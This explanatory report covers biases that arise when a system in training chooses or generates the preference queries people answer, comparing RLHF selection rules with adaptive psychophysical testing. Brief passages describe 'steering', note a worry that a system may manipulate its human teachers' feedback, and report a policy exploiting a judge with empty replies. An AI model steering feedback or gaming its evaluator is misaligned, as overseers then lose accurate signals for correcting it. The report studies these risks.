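# Biases that arise when a system in training chooses which preference questions people answer

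## What does it mean for a system in training to choose the questions?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's choices between its outputs. Developers use it mainly for large language models, because people can more easily say which of two answers they prefer than write a formula for a good one. A preference query shows a person two outputs and asks which is better. The answers to many such queries determine the objective the system is trained to pursue, so misinterpreting them affects the system's behaviour.

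Often the system in training also affects which questions people get. It writes the outputs that they compare, and in some designs its uncertainty determines which outputs are paired. Researchers in psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates physical stimuli to what people perceive, have long chosen questions based on earlier answers. Treutwein (1995), in *Adaptive Psychophysical Procedures*, traces the practice to the arrival of laboratory computers, which could set each stimulus according to the responses so far. Whether the lessons of that work apply to AI training depends on what the system controls.

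### One round of training

The training loop goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), in which simulated robots and Atari-playing agents were trained on people's choices between video clips a second or two long. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the version now standard for language models.

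A round starts with the policy, which is the system itself seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability. Given a prompt, say "Why is my bread so dense?", the policy writes two replies. A person reads both and picks one. Next comes the reward model, a second model that gives every reply a score. A fitting algorithm adjusts it until the scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. That takes an assumption about how scores turn into choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

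$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance of preferring A, a lead of 1 for A gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The predictions depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to every score would change none of them. Choices between pairs therefore cannot show an absolute level of quality.

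The last step changes the policy so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Training on the score alone is risky, since the reward model contains errors and the policy can drift towards whatever it overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for departing from a reference policy, typically the model as it stood before this stage. The penalty is a number β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The policy that strikes the best balance has a simple form:

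$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ gives each reply $y$ its reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, then divided by $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to one. This is optimal because the objective, expected score minus penalty, equals $\beta \log Z$ minus $\beta$ times the divergence of the policy from $\pi^*$, and that divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the policy is $\pi^*$. Real training algorithms only approximate this optimum.

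Suppose the bread question has three possible replies. Reply A names the likely cause, B lists ten causes, and C recommends a different flour.

| Reply | Score | Reference policy | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 20% | 47% | 73% |
| B | 1 | 50% | 43% | 25% |
| C | 0 | 30% | 10% | 2% |

For β = 1 the three weights are 0.2 × e² = 1.48, 0.5 × e = 1.36 and 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. Dividing each by their sum, 3.14, gives the percentages. A smaller β penalises departures less, so the policy moves further towards A.

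The next round draws its replies from the new policy, so the queries change too. Two independent draws from the reference policy pair B with C 30% of the time, but two from the policy for β = 0.5 do so only 1% of the time. This happened without anyone deciding it, because earlier answers lowered C's score and the update then made C rare.

### What the system can control

In this sense, a system chooses the questions if a different system in its place would have led to different questions, whether or not any intention is involved.

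A system in training most commonly chooses the questions by generating the candidates, as in the bread example. This report uses the term policy-dependent querying for cases where the current policy generates or selects the outputs that people compare. A good reason to query this way is that a question about behaviour the policy never produces may be wasted, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains.

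A selection rule, meaning a procedure that picks the next query, adds a further layer of control. The two layers can be seen separately in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind paper by Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026). In its plain online method, the policy writes sixteen responses to a prompt, and two are picked at random for comparison. In its "information-directed" method, the policy also writes sixteen responses, but a hundred variants of the reward model each predict the outcome of all 120 possible pairs, and the rule picks the pair on which the predictions vary most. In one example, the prompt was to classify a remark about getting water from vegetables as positive or negative. The rule ranked "positive" against "Neutral" highest. It ranked "Positive." against "Positive sentiment." lowest, since a person's choice between them would have revealed almost nothing.

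The approach is attractive because it needs less data. Fewer than 20,000 choices were as effective as 200,000 collected from the initial policy. But the choices came from a simulated rater, a large reward model that turned each pair of scores into a probability and drew an answer from it. Such a rater cannot get tired or judge a response against an earlier one, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react to the same stream of questions.

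"Uncertainty" can also mean two things. Variants of a reward model may make different predictions because they were trained on too few answers, which more answers will fix. Or they may all predict that a person is equally likely to pick either output. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that some popular rules for choosing questions select for the second kind of uncertainty, so people get the comparisons that are hardest to make.

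Some systems also choose who answers. Annotators differ in how consistently they choose the better output, and Liu and colleagues describe models that give each annotator a separate consistency parameter, which multiplies the score difference. The system then learns more from a query when it goes to a more suitable person. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) compared an algorithm that picks its human teacher with the same algorithm given teachers at random. On a conference-recommendation task, the version that could pick earned more reward throughout training. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) selects the conversation and the teacher together. Choosing the respondent is harmless as long as annotators want the same things and differ only in care or expertise, but if they want different things, the choice partly determines the answer.

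Finally, the system may word the question. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), a language model writes its own free-form questions for a user and infers preferences from the replies. Asghari and colleagues list as future work having the AI frame a comparison to get more informative feedback.

The wording of a question can change people's answers even when the pair they compare stays the same. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, showed people two paths of a delivery vehicle on a grid. Some people had to say which path they preferred, others which had "better immediate outcomes", and others which reflected "better decision-making". Answers moved a little towards whatever the wording stressed, though with nine people per wording the shift was statistically significant only for immediate outcomes.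 The reward functions learned from the answers also changed. Researchers wrote the questions in this study, so it does not show that a system in training has used wording to influence answers.

### Fixed lists and outside experimenters

The alternative is a list of queries that someone drew up in advance. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls training on such data offline RLHF, and uses online RLHF for training that collects further preferences adaptively as it proceeds. A fixed list is not a neutral sample of all possible questions either, since a language model probably wrote the outputs on it, but the list does not change during training.

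Adaptive querying means choosing the next query based on earlier answers. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, formally define query number $k$ as a function of the $k-1$ queries before it and the answers to them. Treutwein defines an adaptive hearing or vision test in almost the same way, with stimuli in place of queries. In a hearing test, a listener who reports not hearing a tone gets a louder one next, but the range of tones the equipment can play stays the same throughout the session. In policy-dependent querying, by contrast, the answers retrain the policy, which then supplies different material to ask about.

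A training scheme can be adaptive without any selection rule. If the policy learns from each batch of answers, those answers change its outputs and therefore the later queries, even when the outputs are paired at random. A selection rule that chooses from a fixed pool of outputs is adaptive in the same way a hearing test is, so most of the psychophysical results should apply to it fairly directly.

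### The psychometric function

In psychophysics, a curve called the psychometric function relates the strength of a stimulus to the probability that a person gives a certain response. Borst and Goedegebure (2025), in *Tonal Tinnitus Does Not Interfere with Tone Detection*, measured it for people with and without tinnitus, a ringing that has no outside source. Listeners pressed a key when they heard a tone. A short adaptive test first estimated the faintest tone each person could hear. The main test then used a fixed set of eight levels: that estimate, levels 2, 4 and 8 decibels above and below it, and one level that nobody could hear. It presented the inaudible level twenty times and each of the others ten times, in mixed order.

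Plot the share of "yes" answers against the level and the points form an S. The share stays near zero for very faint tones, climbs through the middle and flattens out near 100%. A common formula for the curve, which *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) gives in a general form, is

$$p(x) = \gamma + (1 - \gamma - \lambda)\, F\big(s(x - \alpha)\big)$$

where $x$ is the level of the tone and $F$ is an S-shaped function such as the logistic one in the Bradley–Terry model. The threshold α locates the curve, and $s$ sets how steeply it rises. The guess rate γ allows for "yes" answers to tones that the listener did not hear, and the lapse rate λ for misses of tones that were plainly audible. With a very short tone of 1,000 hertz, Shepherd and Hautus (2024), in *New approaches to the single-interval adjustment matrix yes-no task*, found that 27 listeners taken together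 reached 50% detection at 19.82 decibels.

If we set γ and λ to zero and replace the tone level with a difference between two scores, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model. The parts correspond as follows.

| Detecting a tone | Comparing two outputs |
|---|---|
| Level of the tone | Difference between the two scores |
| Chance of answering "yes" | Chance of preferring the first output |
| Threshold, often the 50% point | Point of indifference, where either choice is equally likely |
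| Slope of the curve | Scale of the scores |
| Guesses and lapses | Choices that ignore the scores |

In the plain Bradley–Terry model, the point of indifference is a score difference of zero. A habit of favouring whichever output appears first would shift that point. The last row also has a counterpart in the original training loop, where Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%.

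The row about slope needs explaining because the Bradley–Terry formula seems to have no slope. Some versions add one. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes a "rationality parameter" that controls how consistently people choose the higher-scoring output, and notes that standard methods hold it fixed. (That literature also writes this parameter as β, but it is unrelated to the β of the penalty.) When the parameter is fixed, any steepness in people's choices has to show up in the scores. For example, if someone prefers reply A to reply B 88% of the time instead of 73%, the fitted gap between the two scores is 2 instead of 1.

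The scale of the rewards matters when training penalises a policy for departing from its reference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that multiplying a reward function by a positive constant leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but that holds only when the policy is trained solely to maximise reward. With the penalty, doubling every score in the bread example has the same effect as halving β, and at β = 1 it raises the share of reply A from 47% to 73%. An overestimated slope therefore makes the policy depart further from its reference than people's answers justify, even if the reward model ranks every reply correctly.

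The correspondence does not extend to the horizontal axis. Calibrated equipment sets a tone's physical intensity, so the experimenter knows it before the listener answers and only has to estimate the curve from the answers. No instrument can measure the score of a reply about bread. The reward model has to infer the scores from the same choices that the scores are meant to explain, so a rule for selecting "pairs close to indifference" can only select pairs that are close according to the current estimates.

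There are other gaps. Treutwein confines his review to stimuli that vary along one dimension and explicitly leaves out problems such as the similarity of words, but two replies can differ in accuracy, length and tone at once. Liu and colleagues observe that classical ranking models compare a fixed set of items, while RLHF compares responses that a model generates as it goes.

### Four meanings of "bias"

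Treutwein defines measurement bias as the gap between a true value and the average estimate of it. He adds that researchers have to study it in simulations, because the true value is unknown in a real experiment. In reward learning, people use "bias" more loosely, for four effects with different causes and remedies.

Small-sample estimation error is the difference between the fitted scores and the true ones that comes from having too few answers. The rule that picked the questions can push these errors in one direction. A diner who visits a new café three times, all on good days, will overrate it, but thirty more visits would correct the rating.

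When a model is too simple to fit all of people's preferences at once, the objective it learns depends on the mix of questions they were asked, even with unlimited answers. For example, you might ask a friend about hundreds of comedies and conclude that she likes short films, a rule that then fails for documentaries.

Altered answers arise when earlier questions change how a person responds to the current one, much as the same room feels warm to someone coming in from the snow and cool to someone leaving a sauna.

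Steering occurs when the system selects, words or directs questions to get answers that move the objective in a direction the system favours. Similarly, a waiter on commission might ask guests "red or white?" without asking whether they want wine. Kaufmann and colleagues note a similar worry that RLHF training may give a system an incentive to manipulate its human teacher into giving feedback that is easier to optimise.

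## How much does adaptive selection save?

Researchers accept these risks because answers are slow and expensive to collect. The classic alternative to adaptive testing is the method of constant stimuli, which presents each of a fixed set of levels the same number of times. In tests of how well people sense the position of their joints, such sessions typically last about 45 minutes, while a clinic needs a result in under 15 (Rinderknecht, Lambercy and Gassert, 2018, *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures*). Measuring how visual thresholds change as an image gets noisier often took more than 2,000 trials (Lesmes, Jeon and colleagues, *Bayesian adaptive estimation of threshold versus contrast external noise functions*). Many trials at fixed levels are wasted because they are far from the threshold; in a hearing test, for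 example, a listener's answer to a very loud tone reveals almost nothing about the faintest tone they can hear.

### Three ways to pick the next stimulus

The simplest adaptive method is the up-down staircase. After a "yes" the next tone is one step quieter, and after a "no" it is one step louder. If $x_n$ is the level on trial $n$, δ the size of the step and $z_n$ the answer (1 for yes, 0 for no), Treutwein writes the rule as

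$$x_{n+1} = x_n - \delta(2z_n - 1)$$

Suppose the first tone is at 30 decibels and the step is 4. A listener who answers yes, yes, no, yes, no, yes gets tones at 30, 26, 22, 26, 22 and 26 decibels. The usual estimate of the threshold is the average of the levels at which the answer changed, which is 24 decibels here.

The staircase hovers around the level where yes and no are equally likely. That level is useless if the listener has to say which of two intervals contained the tone, since guessing is right half the time. A common variant raises the level after any error but lowers it only after two correct answers in a row. It settles where the chance of two correct answers in a row is 50%, so the probability $p$ of a single correct answer satisfies $p^2 = 0.5$, giving $p \approx 0.707$. Neither version needs a formula for the psychometric function. The staircase takes many trials to reach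 the threshold if its steps are too small, and keeps jumping over it if they are too large.

QUEST, which Watson and Pelli published in 1983, uses all the earlier answers to choose each tone. It starts with a probability for each possible threshold, based on experience with other people. King-Smith, Grigsby and colleagues based these probabilities on 18,944 thresholds measured in their laboratory (*Efficient and Unbiased Modifications of the QUEST Threshold Method*, 1994). QUEST presents a tone at the most probable threshold. It then multiplies the probability of each possible threshold by the chance that a listener with that threshold would have given the answer just received, and repeats.

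For example, suppose a listener's threshold can only be 20, 24 or 28 decibels, and listeners with those thresholds hear a 24-decibel tone 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. The listener hears the first two tones, both at 24 decibels.

| Possible threshold | At the start | After one "yes" | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 25% | 45% | 61% |
| 24 dB | 50% | 50% | 38% |
| 28 dB | 25% | 5% | 1% |

The third tone is at 20 decibels, which is now the most probable threshold. In simulations by King-Smith and colleagues, presenting the probability-weighted average of the possible thresholds gave more precise estimates than presenting the most probable one. In the example, using the average would already have moved the tone to 22.4 decibels after the first "yes".

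QUEST assumes that the psychometric function always has the same shape, that the threshold stays constant during the test, and that each answer is independent of the others. Kontsevich and Tyler dropped the first assumption in 1999 with a method that estimates threshold and slope together. It keeps a probability for every combination of the two. Before each trial, it calculates how these probabilities would change after a "yes" and after a "no" at each level it could present. It then presents the level that should leave the least uncertainty on average, measured by entropy, which is zero when one combination is certain and highest when all are equally likely.

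### Why near-even questions are informative

The reason for testing near the threshold also applies to preference queries. Take two replies whose scores differ by $d$, so that under the Bradley–Terry model a person prefers the first with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-d})$. Fisher information measures how much one answer helps to pin down $d$. For an answer with two possible values, it equals the square of the rate at which $p$ changes with $d$, divided by the variance of the answer, $p(1-p)$. On the logistic curve that rate of change is also $p(1-p)$, so

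$$I(d) = \frac{[p(1-p)]^2}{p(1-p)} = p(1-p)$$

The information per answer, $I$, is 0.25 when people are evenly split and 0.09 when 90% prefer the same reply, so an answer about the even pair gives about 2.8 times as much information. The standard error after $n$ answers is roughly $1/\sqrt{nI}$. A hundred answers about an even pair estimate $d$ with a standard error of 0.2, and a pair that splits 90 to 10 needs about 278 answers to reach the same precision.

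The same formula gives a rough upper limit on how many trials adaptive testing can save. Let $u = s(x - \alpha)$ be the distance of a tone from the threshold, multiplied by the slope. A fixed list of seven levels, at $u = -6, -4, -2, 0, 2, 4$ and $6$, yields an average of 0.071 per trial, so an experimenter who could place every trial exactly at the threshold would need about 3.5 times fewer trials. A real method saves less because it has to find the threshold first. The limit is higher if the fixed list covers a wider range.

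### What they miss

Near-even questions reveal nothing about the slope. For the psychometric function $p = 1/(1+e^{-s(x-\alpha)})$, the information about the slope $s$ is

$$I(s) = p(1-p)(x-\alpha)^2$$

At the threshold, where $x = \alpha$, the information is zero because steep and shallow curves both predict 50%. Further away, the squared distance grows while $p(1-p)$ shrinks. Their product peaks at $u \approx \pm 2.4$, where $p$ is about 0.92 or 0.08. The table gives the values for $s = 1$.

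| Probability of "yes" | Information about threshold | Information about slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The fixed list of seven levels yields 0.23 units of information about the slope per trial, roughly half the maximum. A method that always tested exactly at the threshold would yield none. Real threshold-seeking methods stray from the threshold and so yield a little, but the amount is small enough that it is part of why slopes fitted to their data can be very inaccurate.

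In the plain Bradley–Terry model, the slope is part of the scale of the scores, so the corresponding problem is estimating large gaps. Suppose two replies differ by 3 points, so 95% of people prefer the better one. Collecting $n$ answers on that pair estimates the gap with a variance of about $22/n$. Splitting the $n$ answers equally among three pairs that link the two replies in steps of 1 point gives a variance of about $46/n$, even though people are more evenly divided on each of those pairs. Selecting only close calls can therefore rank similar replies well but give an imprecise estimate of the gap between the best and worst replies.

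### Savings in psychophysics

Wang and Reynaud (2023), in *The Random Step Method for Measuring the Point of Subjective Equality*, simulated 10,000 blocks of 100 trials with constant stimuli and 10,000 with a staircase at each of three noise levels. The staircase gave more precise estimates of the midpoint, especially when judgements were not very noisy, but its slope estimates varied notably more.

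They also proposed a compromise method that moves in the direction a staircase would, but to a random level on that side, so some trials still land far from the midpoint. They tested it on four people, two of them authors, who judged which way a cylinder seemed to rotate. With 75, 150 or 300 trials, its estimates were not significantly more precise than those from constant stimuli. Four people are too few to rule out a modest reduction in the number of trials needed, but evidently an adaptive rule does not guarantee a large one.

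Estimating a slope can take far more trials than estimating a threshold. *Efficient Adaptive Sampling of the Psychometric Function by Maximizing Information Gain* describes a method that, like Kontsevich and Tyler's, picks each stimulus to minimise expected entropy. The method took about 30 trials to estimate a threshold and about 500 to estimate a slope with comparable accuracy. If only the threshold matters, assuming a slope can work better than estimating it. *Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds* simulated depth-perception tests to compare five Bayesian methods, including versions of Kontsevich and Tyler's, with a QUEST-like method that assumed a well-chosen slope. The QUEST-like method generally estimated thresholds with the lowest bias and highest precision.

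### Selection rules in reward learning

Selection rules based on uncertainty most commonly use disagreement within an ensemble of reward models, as Zhou and Biyik (2026) explain in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. For example, Asghari and colleagues' "information-directed" method picks the pair with the most varied predictions.

Expected information gain is a different measure. It takes the entropy of the average prediction and subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions:

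$$\text{gain} = H(\bar p) - \overline{H(p_i)}$$

Here $p_i$ is the prediction of model $i$, $\bar p$ is the average prediction, and $H$ is the entropy in bits, which is 1 for a 50% prediction and 0 for a certain one. The table shows how the two rules would rate four pairs if there were only two reward models.

| Model 1 predicts | Model 2 predicts | Variance | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
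| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 70% | 0.04 | 0.12 bits |
| 59% | 99% | 0.04 | 0.21 bits |
| 10% | 90% | 0.16 | 0.53 bits |

Both rules skip the first pair, because the models make the same prediction, that people are evenly split. A rule that picked the most uncertain prediction would have ranked it joint first. The rules differ on the two middle pairs, which have the same variance. Information gain ranks the pair with predictions of 59% and 99% higher, because one answer against the 99% prediction would almost rule out that model. The information gain rule is Kontsevich and Tyler's rule with the parameters of a reward model in place of threshold and slope.

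Zhou and Biyik compared these rules on twelve simulated control tasks, with 60 queries per task and choices generated by the Bradley–Terry model. They tried five ways of representing a reward model's uncertainty. Information gain was the only rule that did at least as well as random queries with all five; disagreement and picking the most uncertain prediction each did worse with at least one. Policies trained on the learned rewards performed about equally well across the five methods, so a better reward model did not necessarily produce a better policy.

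Optimal design, which comes from the statistics of planning experiments, aims to shrink the uncertainty in a model's parameters as a whole. D-optimal design minimises the volume of the region that plausibly contains the true parameters, and G-optimal design minimises the largest uncertainty in any single prediction. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that these criteria consider how wide each confidence interval is but not where it lies. Suppose the score difference for one pair is 3 ± 2 and for another 0.2 ± 0.8. The first interval is wider, yet the better reply in that pair is already clear. Their greedy rule therefore ranks pairs by

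$$\text{width} - |\text{estimated difference}|$$

where "width" is the margin after the ± sign. The first pair scores −1 and the second 0.6, so the rule asks about the second.

In some cases the theoretical saving is large. Zhao and Jun consider $d$ unrelated pairs, where one pair has a tiny score difference ε and the rest have a difference of 1. A G-optimal rule keeps selecting all the pairs until the hard one is settled, which takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ answers. The greedy rule drops the easy pairs early and needs about $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 200 answers instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. These counts are for learning which reply is better in each pair, not by how much.

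They also developed a slower method with a guarantee on the number of answers it needs. The confidence bound behind the guarantee does not hold for adaptively collected answers, so the method finishes by asking all the selected questions again and fitting the final model only to the new answers. Repeating the questions reduces the saving from adaptive selection.

### Recent comparisons with random selection

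Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on stored human choices between replies, from a dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained only a linear layer on the choices and kept the language model that turned replies into numbers frozen. Over 50 runs, with queries in batches of 50, the greedy rule predicted held-out choices more accurately than random selection and four other rules. D-optimal design did well early and then stalled, while the rule that always picks the pair closest to even started slowly and caught up. Reward models trained with the greedy rule also picked better replies from sets of eight, as scored by two larger reward models, though some differences were within the margin of error.

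Picking only near-even pairs did much worse than random selection in another of their experiments, where they applied their slower method to a simulation with 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones. The hard pairs all varied in much the same way. Always asking about the closest pair meant asking about the hard ones repeatedly, so many of the easy pairs kept wide confidence intervals.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, found the largest savings, with a rule designed to pick *uneven* pairs. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote a reply, and a selection rule picked two. A large language model scored both for qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness, and the reply with the higher average counted as preferred. The team used these choices to train a reward model and, separately, to train a policy by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy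 to the choices without a separate reward model. The table shows improvements over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Selection rule | Policy, mean of four benchmarks | Reward model benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Pair with the most uncertain outcome | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two replies that may be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Likely best against likely worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
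| Largest plausible gap | 0.120 | 0.339 |

With either of the last two rules, 5,000 to 10,000 choices produced better policies than 60,000 choices between random pairs, at least a sixfold reduction. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed 40,000 choices to match training on the whole dataset without active selection. Asking about the most uncertain pair produced worse policies than picking pairs at random. Its reward model was slightly better, but the difference was within the noise.

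These results are compatible with the calculation that favours near-even pairs, because DPO uses the answers differently. Fisher information measures how precisely an answer locates a score difference. DPO uses each choice to make the chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected one. If both replies are good, the model learns little from the choice, and the label is more likely to be wrong. Melikidze and colleagues give a similar explanation, and their datasets support it. The rule designed to select two strong replies often did so, which left little contrast to learn from.

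Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, also selected uneven pairs, but found almost no benefit. They used online DPO, in which the current policy generates the candidate replies throughout training. They picked the prompts on which the policy was most uncertain, then the pairs of replies with the largest gap in the scores implied by the policy's probabilities. They trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters, with three runs for each setting. They measured success by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the trained model's reply to the starting model's.

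In most comparisons, active selection did no better than random selection, and sometimes clearly worse. On harmlessness, with a strong reward model as the judge, Qwen3-1.7B had a win rate of 61% after random selection and 62% after active selection. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the win rates were 85% and 66%, respectively. On general instructions, with GPT-5 as the judge, the larger Qwen2.5-7B had win rates of 55% and 49%. Each cycle of querying and updating also took about 20 times as long with active selection, 181 seconds instead of 9.

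Active selection did sometimes prevent a collapse in general ability. When Gemma-2B was trained on harmlessness, random selection lowered its average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks by 10 and 12 percentage points with two of the four judges. With active selection, the changes were under half a point. However, the random runs varied so much (standard deviations of 16 and 14 points) that a single collapsed run out of three could account for each average. The protection also did not extend to training on general instructions. Under one of the judges, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9 points on average with active selection and gained 1 with random selection.

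### Why the results differ

The candidate pool probably explains much of the difference. Thirty models of very different sizes produce both excellent and poor replies for a selection rule to pair, whereas one policy's replies to the same prompt tend to be alike. Oh and colleagues suggest that a policy's own replies are already so relevant that it learns plenty from random pairs. Both accounts are plausible, but neither study changed the pool while keeping the rule fixed. The studies also estimated the gaps differently. Melikidze and colleagues used an ensemble that tracked its own uncertainty, while Oh and colleagues relied on the policy being trained.

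Studies also use different random baselines. In online DPO, even random pairs are adaptive, because they come from the latest policy. Asghari and colleagues measured their tenfold saving against choices between outputs of the initial policy, so it includes the benefit of fresh outputs as well as the benefit of selecting pairs. It is not comparable with a saving over random pairs from the latest policy.

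A judge can also make a failing method look successful. In one of Oh and colleagues' runs, Gemma-2B's replies grew shorter until all sixteen in a sample were empty, yet its win rate rose above 70%. A selection rule that raises the win rate may only be helping the policy exploit the judge faster. Scores on other benchmarks are a useful check, but a different method can come out ahead on them. With GPT-5-mini as the judge on harmlessness, active selection gave better benchmark accuracy in all three models tested, and random selection gave better win rates.

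Most of the answers in these experiments came from models or formulas, and the human choices that Zhao and Jun used had been collected beforehand. People's live answers may be less reliable. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) used simulated teachers with various human failings to test two reward-learning algorithms, both of which selected queries by disagreement. The algorithms did fairly well when the answers were correct, but often poorly when the teacher got one answer in ten wrong. Zhou and Biyik also tested their methods on crowdsourced answers from real people. None of the methods predicted the choices well, which they attribute to differences in what people wanted.

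Whether it is worth asking fewer questions depends on what each answer costs. Oh and colleagues' rule added nearly three minutes of computing to each cycle, which makes little sense if a language model can label another random pair for almost nothing. If doctors have to answer, three minutes of computing may well be cheaper than one more question, provided the rule does reduce the number of questions.

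## Why do estimates from adaptively chosen questions come out too steep?

Fitting a psychometric function to answers from a staircase usually gives about the right threshold, but the slope tends to be too steep. This bias is a small-sample estimation error. Slope estimates are imprecise because questions near the threshold provide little information about the slope. But imprecision alone could make the estimates too shallow just as easily as too steep, so something else must cause the bias.

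### How large the bias is

One set of simulations had 10,000 staircase runs per condition, all starting at the simulated listener's threshold. The step was either a quarter or an eighth of the distance between the levels the listener heard 20% and 80% of the time. Maximum-likelihood fitting, which picks the curve that makes the recorded answers most probable, then estimated a threshold and a slope from each run.

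After 100 trials, the median slope was still about 10% too steep with the larger step and about 20% too steep with the smaller one. Shorter runs were less accurate, and a quarter of the 50-trial runs with the smaller step gave a slope more than twice the true one. The median is the safer summary because some fitted slopes were infinite. If a short run contains only "no" answers up to one level and only "yes" answers from the next, the best-fitting curve is a vertical jump.

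Leek, Hanna and Marshall (1992), in *Estimation of psychometric functions from adaptive tracking procedures*, found the same bias in simulated tests where a listener has to pick which of two, three or four alternatives contained the signal. They ran 1,000 staircases per condition, replacing any that gave an infinite slope, and published formulas for converting a fitted slope into a true one. Working backwards from the formula for two alternatives and a target of 71% correct gives the size of the bias:

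| True slope (their units) | 50 trials | 100 trials | 200 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83% too steep | 41% | 18% |
| 1 | 45% | 26% | 13% |
| 2 | 14% | 13% | 8% |

The overestimate is largest for shallow curves, because the staircase moved in 2-decibel steps whatever the slope, and each step covers only a small part of a shallow curve's rise. With 50 trials, a fourfold range of true slopes shrinks to about a 2.5-fold range of fitted slopes, so short tests also make listeners' slopes look more alike than they are.

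The bias remains under a different method of analysis that skips the formula for the curve. This method takes the share of "yes" answers at each level and requires only that the share never falls as the tone gets louder. For runs of up to 30 trials, the bias can be calculated exactly by going through every possible sequence of answers, about a billion for 30 trials, and weighting each by its probability. After ten trials, a tone that the listener has a 20% chance of hearing gets an average estimate of 8%.

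The Spearman–Kärber method, which calculates the curve's spread directly from those shares, does even worse. In 10,000 simulated runs of 30 trials, its typical slope was 67% too steep, compared with 38% for maximum likelihood. A plausible reason is that it gives a level tested once the same weight as a level tested ten times.

### Two trials are enough

The cause is easiest to see in a test with one tone and at most two trials. Suppose each listener hears the tone with probability $p = 0.8$, and we estimate $p$ as the share of "yes" answers. If everyone gets two trials, the estimate can be 0, 0.5 or 1, but it averages 0.8 over many listeners.

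Now suppose the second trial takes place only if the first answer is "yes".

| Answers | Probability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 0.64 | 1 |
| Yes, no | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| No | 0.20 | 0 |

The average estimate is 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.72. In general it is

$$E[\hat p] = p^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}p(1-p) = p - \tfrac{1}{2}p(1-p)$$

where $\hat p$ is the estimate and $E$ means the average over many repetitions. Every answer was an honest draw with probability 0.8. The estimate is too low because a lucky "yes" gets a second trial that may correct it, and an unlucky "no" does not. A student whose teacher offered a resit only to those who had passed would make the same complaint. Reversing the rule, so that only a "no" leads to a second trial, gives an average of 0.88.

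Real procedures are less strict, but a retest can still be more likely after one answer than after the other. If $r_+$ is the probability of a second trial after a "yes" and $r_-$ the probability after a "no", the average becomes

$$E[\hat p] = p - \tfrac{1}{2}(r_+ - r_-)\,p(1-p)$$

The estimate is unbiased only if the two probabilities are equal.

In a staircase, the chance that a level is tested again depends on the listener's answer. If the listener says "yes" to a tone well below the threshold, the next tone is quieter still. The listener will probably miss that one, so the staircase soon climbs back to the first level and tests it again. If the listener says "no", the staircase moves up towards the threshold and may stay near it for the rest of the run. The quiet level therefore gets more retests after a "yes", which dilute that answer, and its estimated rate of "yes" answers comes out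 too low. Above the threshold the pattern is reversed and the estimates come out too high, so the curve is too steep.

Levels that the staircase never reaches add to the problem. Imagine a run of two trials that starts at the threshold, where the chance of a "yes" is 50%. On the next level down the chance is 33%, and on the next level up it is 67%. The lower level gets a trial only if the first answer is "yes". If the answer is "no", the requirement that the curve never falls forces the estimate for the lower level to zero, since a listener who never hears the louder tone cannot hear the quieter one. The average estimate for the lower level is therefore

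$$0.5 \times 0.33 + 0.5 \times 0 \approx 0.17$$

By the same reasoning, the average for the upper level is 0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 1 ≈ 0.83. The true curve rises by 34 percentage points between the two levels, but the estimated curve rises by about 67, so after only two trials the estimated curve is about twice as steep as it should be.

In longer runs, both mechanisms operate at once and are hard to separate. The staircase eventually tests most of the levels near the threshold, so untested levels contribute less to the bias and uneven retesting accounts for more of it.

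### Repeating each trial removes the bias

A control experiment rules out the crowding of a staircase's trials near the threshold as the reason slopes come out too steep. After each trial of an ordinary staircase, the same tone plays a second time. The first answer determines where the staircase goes next, and only the second enters the analysis. The analysed trials are distributed over the levels exactly as before, but the analysed answers have no influence on which levels get tested or how often.

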